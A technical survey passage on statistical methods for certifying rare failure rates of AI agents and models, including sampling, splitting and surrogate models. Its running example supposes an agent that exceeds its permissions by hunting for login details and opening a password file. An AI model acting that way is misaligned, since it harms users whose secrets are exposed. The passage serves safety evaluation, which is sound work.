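Bishop and colleagues show that the expert can get past this limit by giving some probability to the program having no faults. A long enough test with no failures can then support a claim of any failure probability above zero. They think that for a simple, formally verified program, it is easier to justify believing that it may have no faults than believing in an extremely small but non-zero failure rate. The belief that there may be no faults would be hard to justify for a language-model agent, whose behaviour varies from run to run.

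### Whether a few beliefs are easier to defend

Critics of Bayesian assessment object that priors allow an assessor's optimism to influence the result. The company's example partly supports this objection. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 43% chance of passing the 83-run test, compared with 5% for the 299-run test. The shorter test relies on the prior belief that such an agent is unlikely.

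Zhao and colleagues reply that conservative inference removes a large part of the problem. A full prior such as Beta(1, 299) assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and nobody has evidence for all of those probabilities. Analysts usually choose the prior's shape for mathematical convenience. A statement such as "90% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%" is a single claim that a regulator can examine and reject. This is a good argument against elaborate priors, but the method is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unstated, and it takes the 90% as given. If the evidence justified only 50%, the company would be 68% confident in its limit after 83 clean runs, instead of 95%.

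Experts can find it hard to agree on even one such statement. According to Bishop and colleagues, when the UK licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for the protection software. The regulators accepted 10⁻³ after a review of the whole plant showed this would be enough.

An assessor can also lose the protection by using the wrong worst case. The prior that gives the highest expected failure rate differs from the one that gives the lowest confidence in a limit. If the company is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, the first prior would give it 96% confidence in its 1% limit after 20 clean runs. The second gives the correct figure, 92%, so a company using the first would stop testing too early. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference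 Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives separate worst cases for the probability of running without failure in future.

The theorem also assumes that the runs are independent, so 83 clean runs of the same few scenarios would not be enough. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extend conservative inference to related tests.

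The belief needs evidence from outside the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify separately, such as one that stops a car. The company could put its agent behind an access-control program that blocks actions the agent isn't permitted to take, and support the 90% with the verification of that program and the track record of similar ones. Basing the belief only on the agent's good behaviour in the 200-run test would count that evidence twice. Without separate evidence, the company should plan for the full 299 clean runs.

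## Testing where failures are likely and reweighting the results

The 299-run plan samples jobs in proportion to how often they come up in use. If the agent fails mainly on a few unusual jobs, most of the runs go to jobs it almost always does correctly. Testers can learn more from the same budget by running the risky jobs more often than they occur in use, then giving each of those results less weight.

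### Dividing the tests by risk

Suppose the invented company's repaired agent, which fails about 0.2% of the time, handles stored passwords in one run in 100. It fails in 20% of those runs and in 0.01% of the others. The overall failure probability is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.01%, or 0.21%, and the password runs cause 95% of the failures. But a random sample of 300 runs would include only about three password runs.

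In stratified sampling, the testers divide the work into parts, called strata, and choose how many tests to run in each. If stratum j makes up a share Wⱼ of use and its tests have an observed failure rate of q̂ⱼ, the overall estimate is

p̂ = Σ Wⱼ q̂ⱼ

and its variance is

Σ Wⱼ² qⱼ(1−qⱼ) / nⱼ

where nⱼ is the number of tests in the stratum. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when nⱼ is proportional to Wⱼ√(qⱼ(1−qⱼ)). The table compares four ways to spend 300 tests. The last column gives the upper bound if 20% of the password jobs fail and none of the ordinary jobs do. For the first row, it gives the bound for no failures or one failure, the two most likely results.

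| Password jobs | Ordinary jobs | Standard error, in points | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 (drawn as in use) | About 297 | 0.26 | 1.0% or 1.6% |
| 86 (the best split) | 214 | 0.08 | 2.0% |
| 150 | 150 | 0.09 | 2.7% |
| 286 | 14 | 0.27 | 23% |

Splitting the tests equally reduces the standard error to about a third. Reaching the same precision by sampling jobs in the proportions that occur in use would take about 2,750 tests. The best split is only slightly better, and finding it requires knowing the failure rates in advance. It still gives most of the tests to ordinary jobs, because they make up 99% of the work.

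But the upper bound gets worse. With 150 ordinary jobs and no failures among them, the ordinary failure rate could still be as high as 2.0% at 95% confidence. The 2.7% in the table is higher because it combines separate bounds for the two strata, each at 97.5% confidence, so that both hold together at least 95% of the time. The standard error is small because the true failure rate on ordinary jobs is 0.01%, which the testers don't know. To bring the combined bound down to 1%, they would need about 500 ordinary jobs without a failure, in addition to the 150 password jobs.

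Stratified testing is therefore good for estimating a failure rate and locating failures, but it barely reduces the number of failure-free runs needed to show that the rest of the work is safe. It also requires accurate figures for each stratum's share of the work. If password jobs made up 3% of the work instead of 1%, the true failure probability would be 0.61%. The company should also look at the strata separately, since the overall rate is well below its limit even though the system fails on 20% of the jobs where a mistake could do the most harm.

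### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends this idea from a few strata to individual tasks. The testers draw tasks from a proposal distribution Q in which failures are common, instead of from the operating distribution P. Each result gets the weight

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

and, with y = 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimate from n tests is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ

If half the proposal's draws are password jobs, a password job has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and an ordinary job has a weight of 1.98. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q can draw every task on which the agent might fail in use. Its variance is

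(1/n) [ Σ P(x)² q(x)/Q(x) − p² ]

where the sum covers all tasks and q(x) is again the chance of failing on task x.

The variance is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√q(x). If the agent always passes or always fails each task, this proposal draws only failing tasks, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Every test then has a weight of p, so the variance is zero. Testers can't use this proposal directly, because it requires knowing every q(x), but they can try to approximate it.

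*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly different ideal, with Q(x) proportional to P(x)q(x). The two are the same when each task either always passes or always fails, but they differ for an agent that behaves partly at random. For the company, the second proposal would draw password jobs 95% of the time and have a standard error of 0.26 points, the same as with no reweighting. The variance formula gives this result whenever every task has some chance of failing, so a proposal can produce hundreds of failures without making the estimate more precise.

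A bad proposal can be worse than none. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an infinite variance. This happens when Q rarely draws tasks that are common in use and can fail, so a few results have enormous weights. The usual protection is a defensive mixture, which Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends for making the method more reliable:

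Q(x) = α S(x) + (1−α) P(x)

S is the distribution that favors inputs where failures are likely, and α is the share of tests drawn from it. Q(x) is always at least (1−α)P(x), so no weight P(x)/Q(x) can exceed 1/(1−α). With α = 0.5, the largest possible weight is 2.

### An upper bound for weighted results

A weighted failure doesn't count as one failure in n trials, so the Clopper–Pearson formula no longer applies. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that is valid for any number of tests. If V is the sample variance of the weighted results, B the largest possible weight and β the accepted risk of error, then with confidence 1−β

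p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7B ln(2/β) / (3(n−1))

The last term allows for heavily weighted failures that have not yet appeared in the tests. For the company's 300 tests with an equal split, this term alone is 5.7%, so the bound is far looser than the 2.7% from separate strata. The company would need more than 2,000 tests to bring the bound below 1%.

Dietrich and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights, using simulations fast enough to run a million times. They used a surrogate model (a fast statistical model fitted to earlier simulations) to concentrate the proposal on likely failures. The true failure rate was about 1.37%. Their bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from a million unweighted simulations. The surrogate missed some failures, but the defensive mixture still gave them a chance of being sampled. The gain is small at this sample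 size, and with a few hundred tests the strata are a better choice.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal by trial and error. de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, present it as a general approach to both optimisation and rare-event simulation. In Kim and colleagues' version, each task is a template with several blanks, and the proposal has a separate probability for every value that can fill each blank:

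1. Start with all values equally likely, which here is also the operating distribution.
2. Draw a batch of tasks from the current proposal and run the system on them.
3. Keep the tasks that failed and weight each one by P(x)/Q(x).
4. For each blank, calculate the weighted share of failures in which each value appears.
5. Move the proposal part of the way towards those shares, by a tenth in their experiments.
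6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, here ten.
7. Mix the operating distribution back in as a defence, then estimate the failure rate from the weighted results.

The name comes from step 4, which chooses the proposal closest to the distribution of failures by cross-entropy. That proposal is easier to calculate than the one that minimizes the variance of the estimate. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein report that the two tend to coincide as events become rarer.

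The method can update its proposal only when a batch contains failures. At a failure rate of 0.21%, a first batch of 300 runs would contain none 53% of the time, so the company would often spend its entire budget on the first step. It would do better to list the jobs its engineers consider risky and test those as a stratum.

### Errors on a few numbers

Kim and colleagues tested the method on school-level arithmetic. They turned nine problems into templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differed only in names and numbers. They gave these to three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For each problem, they took a majority vote over several answers and counted a wrong vote or a tie as a failure.

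The failures were concentrated on particular input values. In a problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures involved a ratio with one cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. A proposal distribution that favours these values finds failures quickly.

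The method helped most for Gemini on a problem about harvesting fruit, where it needed 156 times fewer inferences than uniform sampling to reach an interval of the same width. Each vote counts as one inference, however many answers it uses. Most gains were above a factor of 2, but no other pair of model and template gained more than a factor of about 17. In three settings, all with Gemini, the method did slightly worse than uniform sampling.

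The gains also depended on the number of answers per vote. On the fruit problem, the method saved almost nothing with 4 answers, a factor of 2.75 with 8 and a factor of 156 with 16. Voting removes random errors, which brings each problem closer to always passing or always failing. Kim and colleagues' ideal proposal is the right one only in that case, and they acknowledge that the method may work less well on single answers. The company has to judge single runs, because a run that reads a password is a failure whatever the agent would have done on other attempts.

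The savings are less certain than the experiment makes them look. Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers to every problem in advance and drew votes from them, with replacement, instead of generating new answers for each test. This was a reasonable way to repeat the experiment many times, but the intervals don't cover the chance that the stored answers were unrepresentative. The stored answers also gave them a near-exact failure rate, and they calculated the savings only for settings whose 99% intervals contained that rate in 98% to 100% of repetitions. A tester who doesn't already know the failure rate can't select settings this way.

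They also excluded nine of the 27 pairs of model and template because these had no failures in 100,000 problems. For such cases they report an upper bound of 0.00053%, which corresponds to a million trials without a failure, although those trials reused the stored answers. The lowest failure rate they actually estimated was 0.017%. That is 17 times the rate of one in 100,000 that "five nines" refers to, so the experiment does not show that the method can measure rates that low.

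Large samples can reveal differences between models with nearly perfect scores. On one template, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen were both right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen's failure rate was 0.061% and gpt-oss-20b's was 0.025%.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Importance sampling changes which tasks the testers run. Splitting keeps the tasks but restarts the runs that seem to be heading for failure. It writes a rare failure as the last of several nested events, each much likelier once the one before it has happened:

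p = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F_L | F_{L−1})

Suppose now that the company's agent exceeds its permissions only after two earlier steps. It meets an access error in 10% of runs, starts looking for login details in 10% of those, and opens a password file in 20% of those. The failure probability is 10% × 10% × 20%, or 0.2%.

The testers start 100 runs, of which about 10 meet an access error. They save the state of those runs and start 100 continuations from them. About 10 of the continuations look for login details, and the testers start another 100 from there, of which about 20 end in failure. They multiply the three observed shares to get the estimate. If the shares were independent, the squared relative error would be

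Σ (1−pᵢ) / (Nᵢ pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of passing stage i and Nᵢ is the number of runs started there. For the company this gives a relative error of 47%, compared with 129% for 300 complete runs. Direct sampling would need about 2,300 runs to do as well. The real advantage is smaller, because continuations from the same saved run share its history and tend to end in the same way.

The testers must be able to restore everything the agent can affect, including files and accounts, which is practical only in a sealed test environment. The stages must also cover every path to failure. If the agent sometimes alters another team's code without first getting an access error, the estimate will omit those failures no matter how many continuations the testers run.

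### Weighted ensemble sampling

When a language model answers a single prompt, its state is the text so far, which is simple to save. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use this in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer. Their ensemble is a set of partial answers, not of models.

In one method, testers start many answers with equal weights. After the model writes more of each answer, they group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in harm. They then copy some answers and drop others so that each group has about the same number, and split each group's total weight equally among its members. After several rounds, the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the completed answers that are harmful.

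All the text comes from the original model, so the estimate is correct on average however the testers form the groups, though useless groups make it less precise. In the experiments, the best groups were based on the model's internal activations early in the answer and on a harmfulness score later on. Outside testers without access to the activations can use the score alone.

The savings were modest. With one prompt for TinyStories-33M, a very small story-writing model, sampling with the best grouping was as effective as taking about 2.2 times as many direct samples. Using only the score was worse than direct sampling, equivalent to taking 0.4 times as many samples. Over 40 repetitions, the best grouping's average estimate was 4% away from a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. That is little evidence of accuracy, because the reference rate came from about a million direct samples, of which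 only 13 can have been harmful, and so has a relative error of nearly 30%. The estimates also varied widely, with a standard deviation between repetitions of 1.6 times the estimate.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to prompts from three categories, using 1,024 samples each time. The spread between five repetitions can be compared with the standard error of the same number of direct samples:

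| Category | Reference rate | Weighted ensemble estimate and spread | Standard error of direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% ± 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% ± 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% ± 0.07 | 0.16 |

Five repetitions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the method seems to help only in the rarest category. For failure rates of a few per cent, direct sampling is simpler and about as precise.

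The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues reused one set of samples while lowering the harmfulness threshold until the event was almost seven times as common. Two methods that aim their samples at the original definition then underestimated the rate by about 60%, while the weighted ensemble estimates that used activations stayed within about 2% of the reference. The company could face the same problem if it decided after testing that reading another team's private messages was also a failure, because a proposal built to find stolen passwords might never have drawn such a run.

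Liu and colleagues show that the estimate's error follows a bell curve when the number of partial answers is large, but this is not guaranteed for small samples. In the story-writing test, a 95% interval that assumes a bell curve, calculated from one typical repetition, would extend well below zero.

### SCARCE and learned stages

Splitting requires a measure of how close a run is to failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns this measure from labelled examples. A neural network turns each input or answer into a list of numbers, and a formula scores how near that list is to those of known failures. The method then keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the samples, generates more that score at least as high, and repeats until it reaches the failure region. Four stages would reach a probability of about one in 10,000.

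On images of handwritten digits with small random changes, the true misclassification rate averaged 0.40%. SCARCE's estimates also averaged about 0.40%, while an older splitting method gave 0.96%. SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than the older method's. This is good evidence that learned stages can work when the examples separate cleanly and testers can easily generate new inputs.

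The evidence on language models is weaker. Wang and colleagues estimated the chance that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct breaks its safety rules when a small fraction of its users are attackers. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, which direct sampling can measure easily. The overall failure rate was low only because Wang and colleagues multiplied this success rate by an assumed fraction of attackers, such as one in 1,000.

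In this test, a high score didn't match a successful attack closely enough, so they also multiplied the estimate by a correction:

precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that score highly. Precision divided by recall equals the true failure rate divided by the rate of high scores, so the labelled examples used to calculate this correction already contain the failure rate that the method is supposed to find. SCARCE came within 2.6% of the reference rates on average, but this mainly shows that it estimated the rate of high scores well. Wang and colleagues point out that the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%. When they applied the correction from one style of attack to another, the error was about 42%, and it fell to 2.9% only after they recalculated the correction with labelled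 examples of the new style.

Another limitation of SCARCE is that its guarantee gives only a lower bound on the failure rate, while a safety decision needs an upper bound. If each stage does not overestimate its probability on average, the final estimate is at most 1/δ times the true rate with confidence 1−δ. At 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore at least a twentieth of the estimate. Wang and colleagues call this an upper envelope because it limits how far the estimate can exceed the true rate.

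### When a narrow interval is wrong

All these methods can produce an estimate that looks precise but depends on very few results. Suppose the company runs 150 password jobs and 150 ordinary jobs. If 30 password jobs and no ordinary jobs fail, the estimate is 0.20%. If one ordinary job also fails, the estimate rises to 0.86%, and that one failure accounts for 77% of it.

A simple check is to calculate the effective number of failures from the weights of the failing runs:

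(Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective number of failures is 30 for the 30 password failures, but it falls to 1.7 when the extra ordinary failure is included. An assessor should then treat the estimate as resting on one or two failures, however many the test found. A more common formula for the effective sample size, n/(1 + Var(w)), uses the weights of all the tests, including the passes. It is a poor guide to the precision of a failure rate. For the company's design it gives 153, although the 300 tests are as precise as 2,750 direct ones.

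When no ordinary job fails, all the failures have equal weights, so this check reveals no problem. The usual bell-curve interval would be 0.14% to 0.26%. But suppose the ordinary jobs actually fail 1% of the time, which makes the overall failure rate 1.2%. There would still be a 22% chance that all 150 ordinary jobs pass, and the company would then report an interval far below the true rate. With 290 password jobs and 10 ordinary ones, the interval would be even narrower, and the chance that every ordinary job passes would rise to 90%.

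*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem in language models. The estimate can collapse if the proposal rarely produces some important kinds of failure, even when it produces many more failures overall than the original model.

The average weight over all the tests, including passes, can reveal some of these gaps. It should be close to 1. If a proposal drew an ordinary job only once in 1,000 tests, 74% of 300-test samples would contain none. Their average weight would be about 0.01, which would tell the testers that they had covered only about 1% of the work. The check can't detect missing failures within a kind of job that the proposal does draw, such as ordinary jobs that go wrong only when a server is down.

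For a decision about the 1% limit, the company should therefore also calculate an exact upper bound on the failure rate using only the tests drawn from the operating distribution. If 150 of 300 tests are drawn this way and all of them pass, the bound is 2.0%, however many password jobs are among the 150 targeted tests.

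## Predicting expensive tests with surrogate models and ensembles

Importance sampling and splitting get more information out of each run, but every result still comes from an expensive run. A surrogate model, which is a statistical model fitted to a few real tests, replaces some of those runs with predictions. An assessor can apply it to a million tasks at almost no cost, but if its predictions are wrong, making more of them only repeats the same errors.

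The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Describe each possible test by a few features, which are facts known before the run, such as the length of a job.
2. Run a small first set of tests, spread widely over the features.
3. Fit the surrogate to the results.
4. Use its predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next test.
5. Run that test, refit the surrogate, and return to step 4 until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.
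6. Predict the outcome of a large sample of tasks from the operating distribution, and average the predictions.

### A Gaussian process fitted to five tests

Sorokin and Rao (2026), in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes*, note that Gaussian processes are the most popular surrogates for this purpose, because they give an uncertainty at every point as well as a prediction. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. It assumes that the results of any set of tests jointly follow a bell curve, and that tests with similar features have similar results. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the results at x and x′. After some tests, the predictive mean and variance at a new point x are

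m(x) = m₀ + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m₀)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

Here y lists the observed results, m₀ is the result expected before any test, K is the table of covariances between the tested points, and k(x) lists the covariances between x and each tested point. The mean moves from m₀ towards the results of nearby tests. The variance grows with distance from the tested points. It depends on where the tests are but not on their results, so testers can calculate in advance how much a test would reduce it.

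Suppose the invented company's experts score each run by how close it came to exceeding the agent's permissions, with a score of 0 or more counting as a failure. Suppose also, for now, that the agent always gets the same score on the same job, and that the only feature is the job's length in hours. The testers run jobs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 hours, which score −20, −16, −12, −4 and 6. Before the tests, they expected scores around −10 with a standard deviation of 10. Their kernel sets a correlation of 0.9 between jobs one hour apart, 0.9² between jobs two hours apart, and so on.

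With this kernel, a prediction between two tests depends only on those two. Each neighbour gets a weight of 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or 0.497, so the prediction for an 8-hour job is

−10 + 0.497 × (−4 + 10) + 0.497 × (6 + 10) = 0.9

The variance is 100 × (1 − 0.9²)/(1 + 0.9²), or 10.5, so the standard deviation is 3.2. The probability that the score is 0 or more, written π(x), is Φ(m(x)/σ(x)), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. For the 8-hour job, this probability is 61%.

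| Job length | Share of the work | Score, or prediction and standard deviation | Probability of failure, π(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40% | −20 (tested) | 0% |
| 2 hours | 25% | −18.0 ± 3.2 | below 0.001% |
| 3 hours | 15% | −16 (tested) | 0% |
| 4 hours | 8% | −14.0 ± 3.2 | 0.001% |
| 5 hours | 5% | −12 (tested) | 0% |
| 6 hours | 3% | −8.0 ± 3.2 | 0.7% |
| 7 hours | 2% | −4 (tested) | 0% |
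| 8 hours | 1.5% | 0.9 ± 3.2 | 61% |
| 9 hours | 0.5% | 6 (tested) | 100% |

Weighting the last column by the share of the work gives a failure probability of 1.4%. An assessor could instead count every job with π(x) of at least 50% as a failure and every other job as a pass. This plug-in estimate is 2.0%, because it counts all the 8-hour and 9-hour jobs as failures.

### Choosing the next test

The company should test the 8-hour job next. The estimate falls to 0.5% if the job passes and is 2.0% if it fails, so either result would put the estimate clearly on one side of the 1% limit. The company would learn almost nothing from testing the 2-hour job.

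A common rule is therefore to test near the boundary between passes and failures. One measure of how much a task needs testing is its misclassification risk, the chance that the surrogate puts it on the wrong side:

e(x) = min{π(x), 1 − π(x)}

Another measure is the entropy, −π ln π − (1−π) ln(1−π). Both are highest when π is 50%. Neither depends directly on how wide the score's plausible range is, so a job with a wide range still gets a low value if the whole range is far below zero.

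Testers who look only at the boundary they have already found may never find a separate group of failures elsewhere. Booth and Renganathan (2025), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, used search rules that do not always pick the test with the highest entropy, to explore other areas as well. They also tried training the first surrogates only on tasks from the operating distribution. Almost all of these tasks were ordinary, so the surrogates were very poor, and the later tests they suggested did not fix them. The first tests should therefore also cover unusual tasks, even ones that rarely come up in use.

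### Bayesian Safety Validation

For many systems, a test gives only a pass or a failure. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) adapted the loop to this case in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They replaced each pass with a number slightly above 0 and each failure with one slightly below 1, took the log odds, fitted a Gaussian process to them, and converted its predictions back into probabilities.

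Each round adds three tests, one from each of three acquisition rules (rules for choosing the next test). In round t, with c a constant:

- Uncertainty exploration takes the task with the highest σ(x) · P(x)^(1/(ct)).
- Boundary refinement takes the task with the highest [π(x)(1−π(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] · P(x)^(1/(ct)).
- Failure-region sampling draws a task from the operating distribution, restricted to tasks that the surrogate predicts will fail once a margin for uncertainty is added.

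The exponent 1/(ct) shrinks with each round, so early tests concentrate on tasks that are common in use and later tests spread over the whole range.

Moss and colleagues checked the contribution of each rule on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, using 90 tests and averaging over five repetitions:

| Rules used | Relative error of the failure probability |
|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% |
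| Boundary refinement only | 94% |
| Failure-region sampling only | 22% |
| Boundary refinement and failure-region sampling | 25% |
| All three | 4% |

Boundary refinement alone did badly because it refined one failure region and missed the other. Exploration alone did about as well as the full method on this measure, although the full method found many more failures, including a more likely one. So if the company wants only the failure probability, it should be reluctant to cut exploration to make room for more tests near known failures.

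The real application was a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. A flight simulator produced the images, and the two features were the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. A test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. The network failed 571 of 999 tests, a high share because the method favors tests that are likely to fail. The estimated failure probability, weighted by how often each approach was expected in use, was 0.58%, and the estimate settled after just over 400 tests. Direct sampling would have found about six failures in 999 tests, for a relative error of about 40%. The work supplements an application to certify an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

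Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so the case does not show how accurate the 0.58% estimate is. A stable estimate can still be wrong if the surrogate has settled on wrong predictions. Three artificial problems with known answers provide better evidence. The error on these was below 1% after 999 tests, but they also had only two features. Moss and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the operating distribution, which they chose themselves and which flight records could improve.

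For systems whose outcomes vary from run to run, one method uses the surrogate only to choose the tests and estimates the failure probability from the weighted real outcomes. In a simulated navigation task with a failure probability of 0.041%, about 9% of the chosen tests failed, but the experiment used up to 25,000 tests. When the failure probability was 15%, the method was no more precise than direct sampling.

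The runway estimate has no interval, and it depends entirely on the surrogate's predictions. Other work has addressed both problems, most recently in March 2026.

### From misclassification risk to a credible interval

Sorokin and Rao turn the surrogate's own uncertainty into an interval for the failure probability. Let p be the true failure probability and p̂ the plug-in estimate. The derivation has three steps:

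1. The two can differ only because of tasks that the surrogate classifies wrongly. The difference |p − p̂| is therefore at most the share of the work that it misclassifies.
2. Nobody knows that share, but the surrogate gives its expected value, which is the average misclassification risk over the operating distribution, ē = Σ P(x) e(x).
3. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that cannot be negative exceeds 1/α times its expected value with probability at most α.

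So, with probability at least 1−α,

p̂ − ē/α ≤ p ≤ p̂ + ē/α

After the company's five tests, ē is 1.5% × 39% for the 8-hour jobs plus 3% × 0.7% for the 6-hour jobs, or 0.60%. With α = 5%, the margin is 12 percentage points, and the interval is 0% to 14%. If the testers then run the 8-hour job and it scores −1, a pass, the plug-in estimate falls to 0.5%, ē to 0.02%, and the upper end of the interval to 0.9%, below the company's limit.

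The interval is very conservative about the surrogate's uncertainty because Markov's inequality holds for any distribution. The assessor could instead draw many complete curves from the Gaussian process, calculate a failure probability for each, and take percentiles. After the first five tests, this gives a 95% upper bound of 2.0% instead of 14%. Sorokin and Rao tested their Markov-based interval on functions with one to six inputs and known failure probabilities between 0.7% and 50%. It contained the true value each time, and the actual error was usually at least ten times smaller than the margin. They also applied the method to a tsunami simulation, where a failure was a wave higher than three metres.

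Neither kind of interval allows for a wrong kernel. If the company assumed a correlation of 0.7 between jobs one hour apart instead of 0.9, the same six results would give an interval with an upper end of 7.6% instead of 0.9%. The results are only about twice as probable under a correlation of 0.9 as under 0.7, so they barely help the company choose between the two. Sorokin and Rao warn that their results depend strongly on the kernel, the prior mean and their settings. An assessor should therefore report the interval under several plausible kernels, as one would for several priors.

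### Spending real tests to correct the predictions

The plug-in estimate is biased whenever the surrogate makes more mistakes in one direction than the other. In the company's example, the surrogate counts every 8-hour job as a failure, which quadruples the estimate if those jobs pass. Missing real failures is more dangerous, and a smooth surrogate can easily miss a small group of failures surrounded by passes. Averaging over more predictions corrects neither error, so the testers have to use real runs.

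Booth and Renganathan found that searching for the boundary soon stops improving the estimate. In a two-feature example with a budget of 150 tests, the surrogate knew as much about the failure probability after 100 tests as after all 150. They therefore split the budget into two stages:

1. Draw a large fixed sample of M tasks from the operating distribution, and search for the boundary with real tests. After every ten tests, recalculate the plug-in estimate for the M tasks. Stop when two successive changes are smaller than the sampling error √(p̂(1−p̂)/M), provided the search has found at least ten failures.
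2. Spend the remaining tests on the tasks in the sample with the highest entropy, and replace their predictions with the real outcomes.

With y for a real outcome and ŷ for a prediction, the final estimate is

p̂ = (1/M) [ Σ yᵢ + Σ ŷⱼ ]

where the first sum covers the tasks tested in the second stage and the second sum covers all the others.

This design was more accurate than spending the whole budget on the boundary on three of four artificial functions, and about as accurate on the fourth, which was the simplest. The functions had failure probabilities between 0.001% and 0.043%, and the budgets ranged from 150 to 600 tests. The median estimate from importance sampling was usually right, but its estimates varied the most, and Booth and Renganathan conclude that the method is unsuited to such small budgets.

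They also applied the design to a simulation of air flowing around a wing, with seven inputs and nearly 30 minutes of computing per run. A run counted as a failure if its ratio of lift to drag was below 3. Two independent repetitions of 500 runs each gave estimated failure probabilities of 0.0337% and 0.0343%. At that rate, 500 direct runs would have an 84% chance of containing no failures. The agreement is encouraging, but both repetitions used the same kind of surrogate and search rule, so they could have missed the same failures.

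The second stage corrects the surrogate's mistakes only where its predictions are uncertain. If the surrogate gives a job a very high probability of passing, the prediction has low entropy and the testers never check that job. The design therefore removes most of the bias near the known boundary, but it doesn't reduce the bias from failures far from anything the search tried.

Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, return to importance sampling and try to make it work with a few hundred tests. They draw each new batch from a proposal distribution that favours likely failures according to the surrogate, but they keep a share for the operating distribution. This share shrinks slowly, so that the sampling would eventually reach every region. Each test both improves the surrogate and contributes to the estimate:

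p̂ = (1/M) Σ w(xᵢ) ŷ(xᵢ) + (1/N) Σ w(xⱼ) [yⱼ − ŷ(xⱼ)]

The first sum is over many surrogate predictions, the second is over the N real tests, and w is the importance weight. Prediction-powered inference has the same structure but uses a model grader instead of the surrogate.

In their experiments, the method estimated a failure probability of 0.035% for a loaded beam after about 75 runs and 0.0005% for a rotating shaft after fewer than 100. These are impressive savings for problems with four and five inputs. But the paper's claim that the estimate is unbiased is questionable, because the second sum uses the same tests that trained the surrogate. A Gaussian process without a noise term reproduces its training results exactly, so every difference yⱼ − ŷ(xⱼ) is zero and the estimate reduces to the plug-in estimate. Sorokin and Rao also warn that using the same runs to build a proposal and calculate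 the estimate introduces bias. The good results probably come more from the surrogate's accuracy on smooth, low-dimensional problems than from the correction.

The correction would work if the testers finalized the surrogate first and then calculated the differences on new runs, but those runs would have to come out of the same budget.

### Ensembles

A Gaussian process calculates its uncertainty from a formula. Many other models, such as neural networks and decision trees, give only a prediction. An assessor can estimate their uncertainty with an ensemble, which is several models fitted to the same problem. The assessor makes the models differ by fitting each one to a different bootstrap sample of the scenarios or by starting each fit from different random values.

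Each model in the ensemble predicts a failure probability for every task in the same large sample from the operating distribution. The average of its predictions is that model's estimate of the overall failure rate. Suppose five models fitted to the company's tests give estimates of 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.7%, 0.9% and 1.9%. The mean is 0.9% and the standard deviation is 0.6 percentage points, so the estimates vary too much to show whether the agent meets its limit.

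Calculating one overall failure rate per ensemble member, and only then measuring how much the members disagree, preserves the correlation between each member's errors. A member that overestimates the risk of one password job probably overestimates the risk of all of them. If the assessor instead measured the disagreement separately for each task and treated those errors as independent, they would nearly cancel out over 10,000 tasks, and the interval would be far too narrow.

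The highest estimate from a five-member ensemble is not a 95% upper bound. Even if the members were random draws from a correct posterior distribution, the highest of five would fall below its 95th percentile 77% of the time. It would take 59 members to reduce that chance to 5%. Members often take little compute to fit, so an assessor can usually fit hundreds and take percentiles directly. But an ensemble's spread may not match a posterior distribution, so its coverage has to be checked on real tests.

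### Disagreement and outcome noise

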